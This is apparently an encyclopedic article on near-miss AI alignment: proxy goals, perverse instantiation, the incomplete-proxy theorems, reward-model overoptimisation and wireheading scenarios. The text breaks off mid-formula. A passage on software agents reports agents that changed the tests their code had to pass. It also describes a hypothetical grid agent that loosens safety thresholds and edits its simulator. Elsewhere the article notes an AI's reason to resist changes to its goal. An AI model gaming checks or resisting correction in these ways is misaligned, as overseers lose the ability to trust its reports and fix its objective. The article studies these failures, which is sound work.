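# Near-miss alignment and the distorted preservation of humanity

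## What a near miss is and how it differs from indifference

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In this field, a near miss is an outcome in which a powerful AI's goals come close to human values but differ from them in a way that ruins the result. A common illustration is an AI whose designers told it to make people happy. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a version that the psychologist Gary Marcus gave in the *New Yorker* in 2012, in which an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. If the arrangement is permanent, people in this future are alive, healthy and content, but they do nothing, know nobody and cannot leave.

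The usual contrast to a near miss is an indifferent AI, which kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not refer to humans at all. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In the retelling in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the machine converts sand, water, air and human beings alike, since all are usable matter. Bostrom also describes a subtler failure. A superintelligence could create a "false utopia", a state that people today would judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

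People fare differently in the two cases because they play different parts in the AI's goal. To the paperclip maker, they are raw material or an obstacle. The AI with the drip needs living people, so it has a reason to protect them and to stop them from unplugging themselves. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, compares humans to horses, which have outlasted their economic use because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around might keep them too, but it's an open question what condition it would keep them in. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe from AI: extinction, and survival with a permanent loss of control over the world. Indifference leads most directly to extinction, while many near misses would be catastrophes of the second kind.

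### The term

Brian Tomasik, who writes about large-scale suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, uses "near miss" in the dictionary sense of something that falls just short of success, and points to a 2014 explanation of the idea by David Althaus. In alignment, this means an attempt that almost succeeds but ends in disaster. The everyday safety sense is nearly the opposite. There, a near miss is an incident in which nobody got hurt and nothing broke, although a slight shift in time or position could easily have caused harm.

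Tomasik also gives a general form that applies to humans. One agent tries to convey a goal to another, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the outcome is worse than if the first agent had conveyed nothing. His example is the Buddhist custom of releasing doomed animals as an act of mercy. Where the custom has become a trade, hunters trap birds so that people can buy and free them, then wait to catch the same birds again. Nobody would put the birds through this if nobody cared about animals. This form has a comparison built into it, with no attempt at all as the baseline. The broader definition has none: a drugged humanity is a near miss whether or not it is worse than a dead one. (Tomasik's own interest is in the possibility that some near misses would contain far more suffering than a universe of paperclips, a view he holds loosely.)

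An AI's goal can be close to the right one in content and still have terrible results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say alignment does not vary along a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. They also distinguish two situations that could both be described as "caring a little". In the first, an AI has exactly the right human values but gives them little weight among its other aims, so people get a small but good share of the future. In the second, it has picked up some human values, missed others and distorted the rest, and it pursues that mixture with all its power. The second case is a near miss. The likelihood of the first is disputed. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*,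 from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a carefully built AI could in principle tolerate some error.

### Goals and optimisation pressure

Saying that an AI has goals need not imply that it feels or wishes anything. On Dung's minimal account, a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is typically the case when the system moves toward the same state from many different situations and maintains it despite disturbances. For example, an observer can often predict a chess program's next moves by assuming that it aims to capture the queen, and for Dung that is enough to say it has that goal. He distinguishes goals from ability, so a crude chess program that loses to mediocre players still has the goal of winning, and its makers have a capability problem rather than an alignment problem. In a near miss, the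 AI is very good at achieving its goal, but the goal is slightly wrong.

Two of Bostrom's claims, which Dung sets out without judging them, explain why greater intelligence might not lead an AI to correct a mistaken goal. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving goals, can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that survival, resources and power help with a wide range of final goals, so an AI with any of those goals has an incentive to seek them. Bostrom had already argued that an agent that aims at X has a reason not to become one that aims at Y if it expects the change to lead to less X. He meant this as reassurance that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but the argument applies equally to one that is almost friendly, which gives a reason to expect the mistake to last. The argument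 concerns an idealised agent with one clearly defined top goal, and Bostrom doubted that humans are such agents.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for states that score higher on its goal. It covers both how many options the system can reach and how far it will depart from ordinary ones to gain a little more. A rough goal can work quite well under weak pressure. If an AI is meant to make people smile and can only choose which joke to tell, it has to amuse them, but an AI that can rearrange matter has easier methods. Yudkowsky raised this problem against Bill Hibbard's proposal to build superintelligence around human happiness. If the AI learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces, even a million pictures might not rule out a microscopic smiley if none of them showed one, and the AI could end up tiling the galaxy with smileys. Smiles are a proxy, a measurable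 stand-in for what the designers wanted. This is a borderline case of a near miss, because the goal began close to human happiness but the proxy does not require any humans, so people fare no better than they do with the paperclips. People survive in a damaged form only if they are the best available means of satisfying the goal, or part of what the goal is about.

Hibbard replied that the story assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore turned this reply into a general argument. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise and its reasoning sometimes fails, so if its makers protested that they never meant the drip, it would have strong evidence of an error. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore finds incoherent in a system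 that knows its own limits. He blamed the scary stories on one imagined design, a logical reasoner with explicit goal statements and a number to maximise, and observed that nobody had come close to building a general intelligence that way. Human minds seemed to him to work by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that context affects every decision.

The usual answer is that an AI could understand an intention without being motivated to serve it. Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, expects that an AI would eventually understand what its makers intended, but considers it an open question whether it would care. This answers the charge of stupidity but not Loosemore's point about design. The smiley story assumes a fixed formula at the centre of the machine, whereas today's language models have no such formula, and their goals, to the extent they have any, come from training.

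### How a language model acquires its aims

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjust the numbers to raise the probability it gives the piece that actually came next. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a ransom note. It has learned a great deal about what people value, but nothing in pretraining directs it to act on that knowledge.

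Developers then train it on human judgements, most famously by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

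Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a 2-point lead for A means that about 88 per cent should choose A. The developers fit the scores to the recorded choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They usually add a penalty for straying far from the pretrained model, which limits optimisation pressure. Some later methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, another later method, the model criticises its own answers against written principles, and developers train it on the results.

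The aims that emerge from training can differ from the intended ones for several reasons. Raters mark the answer they prefer, which may not be the one that does them most good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) observes that the method is neutral between value systems, and that the preferences it learns from need not match a fuller idea of flourishing. The reward model extrapolates from a limited sample of judgements. Finally, the language model may acquire an internal objective that only correlated with high scores during training. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, and use "outer alignment" for choosing the right objective. The training steps are ordinary engineering that anyone can inspect, but the claim that these gaps would widen into a near miss in a far more powerful system is conjecture, since nobody has built such a system.

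### Three theories of welfare

Even a perfect training method would need a target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories of welfare into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Each type of theory suggests a different proxy for welfare, which can fail in its own way.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. The natural proxies are self-reports, questionnaires and, for a machine with access to the brain, neural activity. The easiest way to raise all of them is wireheading, which means producing contentment by acting directly on the brain instead of improving the person's life. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that is told "Make us happy" and implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. The classic objection to hedonism is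 Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. A determined hedonist can reply that permanent drugged contentment may not be a miss if the contentment is real, and that the failure begins only where people report a bliss they do not feel. The encyclopedia argues that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of Nozick's case. Whether the opening example counts as a near miss therefore depends on a judgement about welfare.

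Desire theories equate welfare with getting what one wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes two assessments that this is the dominant view among economists and philosophers. It appealed to economists for the practical reason that they can observe choices but not pleasure. It also explains what is missing in an experience machine, where someone who wants to write a novel only seems to write one, and so doesn't get what they wanted. The proxy for welfare is what people choose or ask for, and an AI can improve its score by changing what they want. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, with a free and endless supply. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so if we simply add up satisfied desires, the addict's life keeps getting better. Philosophers have repaired the theory by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole,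 or by counting what a person would want if fully informed. But nobody can tell from behaviour what a person would want if fully informed, so a designer who adopted that version would still need a proxy.

Objective list theories name goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit a person independently of pleasure or desire. A common objection is that a person might not care at all about such a good. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), considers aligning AI with well-being in roughly this objective sense, and thinks disagreement about its core elements is fairly narrow. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment is a convenient proxy. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* reasonably points out that electrodes in the pleasure centres would not satisfy such a list. A longer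 list rules out the crudest failures, but it can still omit something, and a system can satisfy an entry in form only. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except the taste for novelty and repeats the same "best" day for ever. They think this implausible, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely have got the last value right too. An AI following a list might also force good things on people who refuse them. One remedy is to put autonomy on the list, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a view about what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it.

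### Ways in which care can go wrong

The table sorts the failures by what the AI gets wrong. Most of the examples come from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and Reducing Suffering. They are possibilities, and no one offers them as forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that events will never begin this way, or will turn out much weirder if they do. A failure can also be of more than one kind. Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a slightly mistaken idea of a happy mind, so it creates vast numbers of new beings with severe mental illness. That AI aims for the wrong state, and its intended beneficiaries are not the people who gave the instruction.

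| Failure | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | Raises a proxy that has come apart from welfare | Microscopic smileys in place of happy people |
| Wrong state | Holds people in a condition that lacks part of a good life | Permanent drugged contentment; one "best" day without end |
| Wrong beneficiary | Serves beings other than those its makers had in mind | A paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
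| Altered wants | Changes what people want until its aim is easy to meet | A humanity that matures only in directions the AI prefers |
| Lost power | Provides for people who cannot change the terms on which they live | Government by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years |
| Reversed sign | Minimises what its makers told it to maximise | One wrong minus sign in an otherwise perfect statement of human values |

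## How maximising a measure of welfare destroys welfare

The best-known argument over proxies for welfare is Yudkowsky's dispute about smiles with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

### The dispute over smiles

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected governing intelligent machines by laws such as Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he feared a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines whose learning was guided by love for all humans. Designers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines to reward or discourage their behaviour. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, as well as measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. Hibbard warned that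 if designers reduced these values to a single number, such as average happiness, a machine might earn reward for the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

Yudkowsky raised his objection about molecular smileys in a draft book chapter circulated in 2006. Hibbard (2006) answered within days in a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers*. He complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a failed army experiment in image recognition, had assumed a poor implementation, and had ignored his newer work. He wrote that machines would recognise human expressions better than people do by the time anyone could build a superintelligence. He added in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that even the simple neural networks of the day could learn to tell a smiley from a face.

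Hibbard was right about ordinary images, and today's systems make the distinction easily. But a machine searching for the highest score does not confine itself to ordinary images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015) that image classifiers could give confident labels to pictures no person would recognise as anything. A classifier can therefore be accurate on every photograph its makers think of and still give its top score to something they would reject.

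Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, arguing that training examples alone can never determine the meaning of "smile". A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all those images into smiles and non-smiles is a different concept, which makes 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Any realistic set of labelled examples rules out only some of them. How the machine generalises from the examples determines whether it counts molecular smileys as smiles.

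Yudkowsky thinks people find the answer obvious because they consult their values without noticing. They would call the Mona Lisa's expression a smile if they were classifying paintings, but they reject the molecular smiley because they don't want a galaxy full of them. He calls it a fallacy to expect a simple word to convey all of those values. Rob Bensinger, commenting on the essay, added that it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence too stupid to understand human values, but an earlier AI could be clever enough to design its successors and still lack that understanding.

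Yudkowsky then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the machine learns exactly the concept Hibbard wanted, covering only the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. Hibbard's reply does not answer this version, because the machine recognises smiles correctly. This version is also a clearer near miss than the smileys, since the objective now requires human faces.

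By then Hibbard had revised his design in a 2004 paper, which he quoted in his message. One set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's model of human happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it recognised, while another set learned how to act. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would manufacture things that resembled programmers saying yes. Neither man had a working system or a formal model, and they never settled the point. Later mathematical work supports one idea in the revision, that people should keep correcting the objective while the machine runs.

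Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called this pattern "perverse instantiation". Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains it as an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Bostrom's example is again the goal of making people smile, which an AI could meet by paralysing their facial muscles, although the programmers would have had jokes in mind. An account of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says that such methods don't occur to people because of natural human biases and filters, which an AI may lack. If the goal is happiness instead of smiles, the AI can take a similar shortcut by acting on the brain, as with the pleasure electrodes that Bostrom also described in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014). A reading-group summary,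 *Superintelligence 12*, lists perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures, which it defines as those that involve human extinction. That definition fits the smileys better than the facial paralysis, which people would survive.

### A value left out of the objective

An objective can also fail because it omits something people value, even when every measure in it is sound. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case mathematically.

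The world in this model has L attributes, each of which a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Past some point, more of one attribute therefore means less of another. No attribute i can fall below its floor b_i. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function, which is the robot's only connection to what the person wants. The proxy rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step, passing only through feasible states, until proxy utility is as high as it can go.

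Their first theorem states that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have higher proxy utility, so the process would not have settled.

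A small example shows what this does to people. Let h, f and c stand for health, freedom and company, with

U = ln h + ln f + ln c

and a budget of h + f + c ≤ 9. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and losing the last of any good is very costly. Let the floor for each good be 0.01. The designers leave freedom out, perhaps because they can't measure it, and tell the robot to maximise ln h + ln c.

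| State | Health | Freedom | Company | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Spare budget spent | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.51 | 3.20 |
| Freedom reduced to 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Freedom at its floor | 4.495 | 0.01 | 4.495 | 3.01 | −1.60 |
| Best possible for people | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |

The robot begins with 3 unspent units of budget. It divides them between health and company, which makes people much better off. A designer checking the project at this stage will see proxy and true utility rising together. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking from freedom. Moving the next small amount from freedom to health lowers true utility by 0.50 per unit through lost freedom and raises it by only 0.29 through better health, but the proxy counts only the gain. Between the second state and the fourth, proxy utility rises by 0.50 and true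 utility falls by 4.80. In the end, people are healthy and have plenty of company, because the objective requires both, but they have almost no freedom.

How bad the final state is depends on how far freedom can fall. If some outside limit kept freedom from falling below 1, the robot would stop at the third state, which is worse than the second but still better than the start. People end up worse off than at the start only if freedom can fall below about 0.44. If the limit were one millionth, U would end at about −10.8.

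The second theorem makes this dependence precise. Suppose that, for every value of u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails. Roughly, the condition requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It typically holds where goods have diminishing returns, and it holds in the example above once each good is measured by its logarithm. It would not hold if enough health could fully compensate people for any loss of freedom. With U = h + f + c and the same budget, utility would stay at 9 however much freedom the robot removed.

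The theorems are proved, so any doubt must be about their assumptions. One is that every valued good competes for the same resources. An AI that could make people healthier without using anything freedom depends on would have no motive to reduce freedom. In practice, some goods also support each other, as when people who can choose their friends have better company. Another assumption is that the robot pushes the proxy to its maximum. The model also assumes that each named attribute is the real thing, so that "health" in the proxy is health and not a reading on a medical device, which gives designers an advantage they lack in the smile stories.

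Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the objective includes. These results illustrate the theorem and do not come from a real platform.

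They also prove that two changes can help. One is to require the robot to leave the unmentioned attributes exactly as it found them, in which case a suitable proxy rises only when utility rises. In the example, such a robot would stop at the second state, where U is 3.20. But the designers would have to protect many things they had not managed to write down.

The other change is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This does nothing against the worst imaginable robot, which could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. The only safe move with such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted good only when doing so lets it produce more of the named ones. The person always names the attributes that matter most at the margin, and updates the list as circumstances change.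 In the example, freedom would be the scarcest good after the first step, so the person would name it next. If the robot moves slowly enough between revisions, each interval brings an improvement. With both changes, the process converges on the best feasible state, which here is 3 units of each good. This all requires that the robot not interfere with the revisions.

### Learned measures under optimisation pressure

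In practice, developers rarely write a list of attributes. They train a reward model on human judgements, and the model can be wrong in ways nobody intended. This worry reflects Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability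 distributions differ) between its outputs before and after optimisation. When they simply generated n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α describes how useful the proxy is at first and β how quickly it goes wrong. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score would peak at 2.5 when d is 5 and be back at zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning they fitted a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, went wrong later. The decline was real, but it was a decline in how a second model scored written answers, and nobody's life got worse.

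The usual penalty for straying from the pretrained model is based on the same KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso examined when this penalty is enough. They treated the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If very large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true value, moderate optimisation still finds better answers. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning enormous ones are less rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the pretrained model, even though its answers are no better than before. The existing reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so their warning of catastrophe concerns possible future rewards.

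The gap between measure and intention has since appeared in AI agents that write software. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite recent reports of agents that changed the tests their code had to pass. They also imagine a stronger agent that runs the software for an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The outage count is lower than ever, but the grid is close to a catastrophic blackout. Designers could correct each trick once they knew about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

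In their paper, they ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but this also leaves the method open.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random *objective* will rearrange the world to suit it, and the result may look nothing like the world people know. They call the value of the best uninformed behaviour V₀ and the value of maximising the best uninformed objective V̄, and argue that V̄ is normally far lower. An outcome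 is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between the two. The designer's objective then has to carry at least this many bits of information about what the designer really wants:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are, as the highest average chance that a capable agent aiming at one particular outcome could bring it about. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the two given probabilities of heads, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results from maximising an uninformed objective. The requirement is larger when safe outcomes are rare. It is also larger when any given outcome is unlikely to be available, because the designer then has to specify many alternatives.

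The bound depends heavily on its inputs. If V† is 0.5 and the second term is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome also has a one in a billion chance, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far more than anyone could convey by rating answers, but computers routinely handle files of that size. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly greater, because an outcome in their sense is a whole future course of events. Describing one might take terabytes, and a designer might have to cover millions or billions of them.

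They also assume that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that people hate being paralysed would tell the agent nothing about whether they would hate being tied up. This assumption matters a great deal because real learning systems work by generalising from one case to another. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, with the agent generalising perfectly within each group but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, and leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later work. They say their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they note that today's systems usually run with their parameters frozen, without explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective, and that it remains an open question when such systems are safe.

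The two models imply different outcomes for people. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the goods named in the objective stay plentiful and the unnamed ones collapse, so people survive in the damaged state typical of a near miss. In the catastrophes Marklund and colleagues consider, an objective with too little information can leave people little better off than an arbitrary one would. In that case, an AI that started out closer to human values than the paperclip maker would do about as much harm.

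### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he claimed that a future not shaped by detailed, reliable inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* and quotes its central idea: "A single blow and all value shatters." Yudkowsky meant that several possible errors would have this effect, not that all of them would. For example, losing boredom would allow the "best" day to be repeated endlessly, losing concern for contact with reality would allow experience machines for everyone, and losing consciousness would leave a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

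All three cases delete a whole value and leave the rest intact. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. The examples don't cover an AI that cared about novelty a little less than people do. Yudkowsky makes the broader claim elsewhere. He expects that if someone wrote an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it at random, the value of the resulting futures would fall off rapidly.

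Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that maximising a slightly wrong measure of welfare destroys welfare is a version of Goodhart's law called extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions may agree closely over the limited range of situations in which anyone has compared them, but intense optimisation searches a far larger range, where the correlation may break down. If it does, you should expect the state that scores highest on the slightly wrong function to be no better than a state picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to people. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

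Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument isn't specific to machines. Human beings also have slightly different values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life in an experience machine, and on Yudkowsky's account their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. People who agree on everyday questions can also disagree completely at the extremes. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, both oppose cruelty today. Given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different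 ideas of perfect pleasure. Taken far enough, the argument applies even to one's own future self, whose values may have shifted after reading a book or falling in love.

Yudkowsky does not hold that extreme view, and Carlsmith does not attribute it to him. One way to avoid it is to say that people's values would converge if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another is to say that humans are much closer to each other than any AI will be to them, since they share bodies, genes and upbringing. That is true, but the argument as stated does not specify how close is close enough. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct mistaken beliefs, whereas nothing comparable corrects mistaken values, but this applies to people too. So anyone who thinks that a thoughtful stranger with great power would probably produce a decent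 future, as Carlsmith thinks many humans would, has to accept that somewhat mistaken values can still produce one. How much error is tolerable in an AI's values depends on the particular AI.

The objection weakens the argument without refuting it. Most people might really make terrible rulers of the universe. We can't test this against history, because no human has ever had that kind of power. Even the worst tyrants had limited means, and other people could refuse, resist or outlive them.

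Much of the fragility comes from the power that Yudkowsky's scenario gives the AI. He imagines a system that works out a consistent set of goals, takes control and optimises everything within reach, and he thinks such a system's goals would have to be exactly right. The goals can be less exact if the system optimises less hard. Marklund and colleagues add to the agent's objective a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour, and a parameter λ that sets how hard the agent optimises. They then prove Goldilocks' Law, which says that however few bits the designer can convey, under a mild condition some proxy and some positive λ give a better outcome on average than V₀. The proof shows that a safe and useful setting exists, but gives no general way to find it before the agent has gone past it. An agent held back from the worst outcomes will also usually miss the best ones.

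Designers could also give the AI goals that it can satisfy completely. People's desires for comfort and status may reach a point where more makes little difference. Carlsmith asks why, if that makes humans safer, designers could not build AIs the same way. In the worked example, a robot that wanted only health and company at 3.5 each would have no direct reason to take anything from freedom, though it might still take precautions against losing what it had.

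Correcting the AI's objective later leaves the most room for error, because people do not have to get it right the first time. Marklund and colleagues proved their bound for an objective fixed in advance, and they suggest it might not apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want. But people have to notice the damage while they can still reverse it, and the AI has to let them change its objective, although Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its current goal.

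## Humans kept in bliss, asleep or unchanged

Some objectives would leave people unable to notice or correct the mistake. An AI told to maximise pleasure, prevent harm or provide the best possible day might score highest by holding people in one state permanently. Nobody has built an AI that could do this, so these outcomes are deductions from stated objectives.

### Pleasure by direct stimulation

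An AI that maximises the total pleasure of living people has a strong reason to use wireheading, or direct stimulation of the brain, because friends, food and music take effort, sometimes disappoint and lose their appeal after a while. The AI would also have no reason to let anyone stop, because an hour of anything less pleasant would lower the total.

The best-known evidence that such stimulation might work comes from rats. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds, a psychologist, put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open enclosure and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that the current acted as a reward, so the animals repeated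 whatever brought it on. In later tests, rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Some pressed up to 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest, according to the Macmillan textbook illustration *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

Olds called these sites pleasure centres, but later research distinguished the pleasure of a reward from the urge to get it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pleasure "liking" and the urge "wanting". In a passage quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, they attribute wanting to large and robust brain systems that include the chemical dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on it.

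Experiments on people support the distinction between wanting and liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, does not make ordinary people rate their pleasure higher. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, interfering with dopamine makes people want less of a food or drug, but they say they like it just as much. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that in addiction, wanting grows while liking need not change.

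The lever pressing therefore shows that the rats wanted the current, but not that they enjoyed it. The dopamine drip in Marcus's example might make people crave more without making them happier. An AI that measured pleasure by how hard people worked for a stimulus would count the drip as a success, although a hedonist would have as much reason as anyone to call it a disaster.

Real bliss is probably harder to produce. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes several small brain regions where drugs or other interventions do increase liking. Researchers often gauge liking by animals' facial movements when they taste something sweet, so this measure is a proxy for pleasure, much like a smile. A stronger reaction to sugar is also very different from continuous happiness in a human.

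### Safety by sedation or suspension

An AI that minimises harm or death has less reason to give people pleasure. It could keep them alive but unconscious under sedation. It might instead choose suspension, a hypothetical state in which the body's processes, including ageing, almost stop and doctors could in principle revive the person. The invented scores in this table show how the choice depends on the objective.

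| State | Pleasure (0–10) | Pain (0–10) | Deaths a year per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Direct stimulation | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Sedation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Painless killing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

An AI that maximises pleasure minus pain chooses stimulation, which scores 10 against 3 for ordinary life. If it only minimises pain, every state except ordinary life gets a perfect score, and killing everyone painlessly may be the easiest to bring about. So minimising pain gives the AI a reason to keep people asleep only if the objective also rules out killing them.

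An AI that minimises deaths would put people in suspended animation, because awake people have accidents and sedated people still age. It would have no reason to revive anyone, since that would put them at risk again. It would also prevent births, because anyone born can die. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a milder possibility, in which an AI separates people so they can't kill each other.

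The designers could avoid this by counting the loss of waking life as a harm. But they would then need to define and measure what makes waking life worth having, and they may have asked for safety because it seemed easier to specify.

### One best day

The endlessly repeated day from *Value is Fragile* follows from an objective that scores each day separately. If v(d) is the value of day d, the AI maximises

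v(d₁) + v(d₂) + v(d₃) + …

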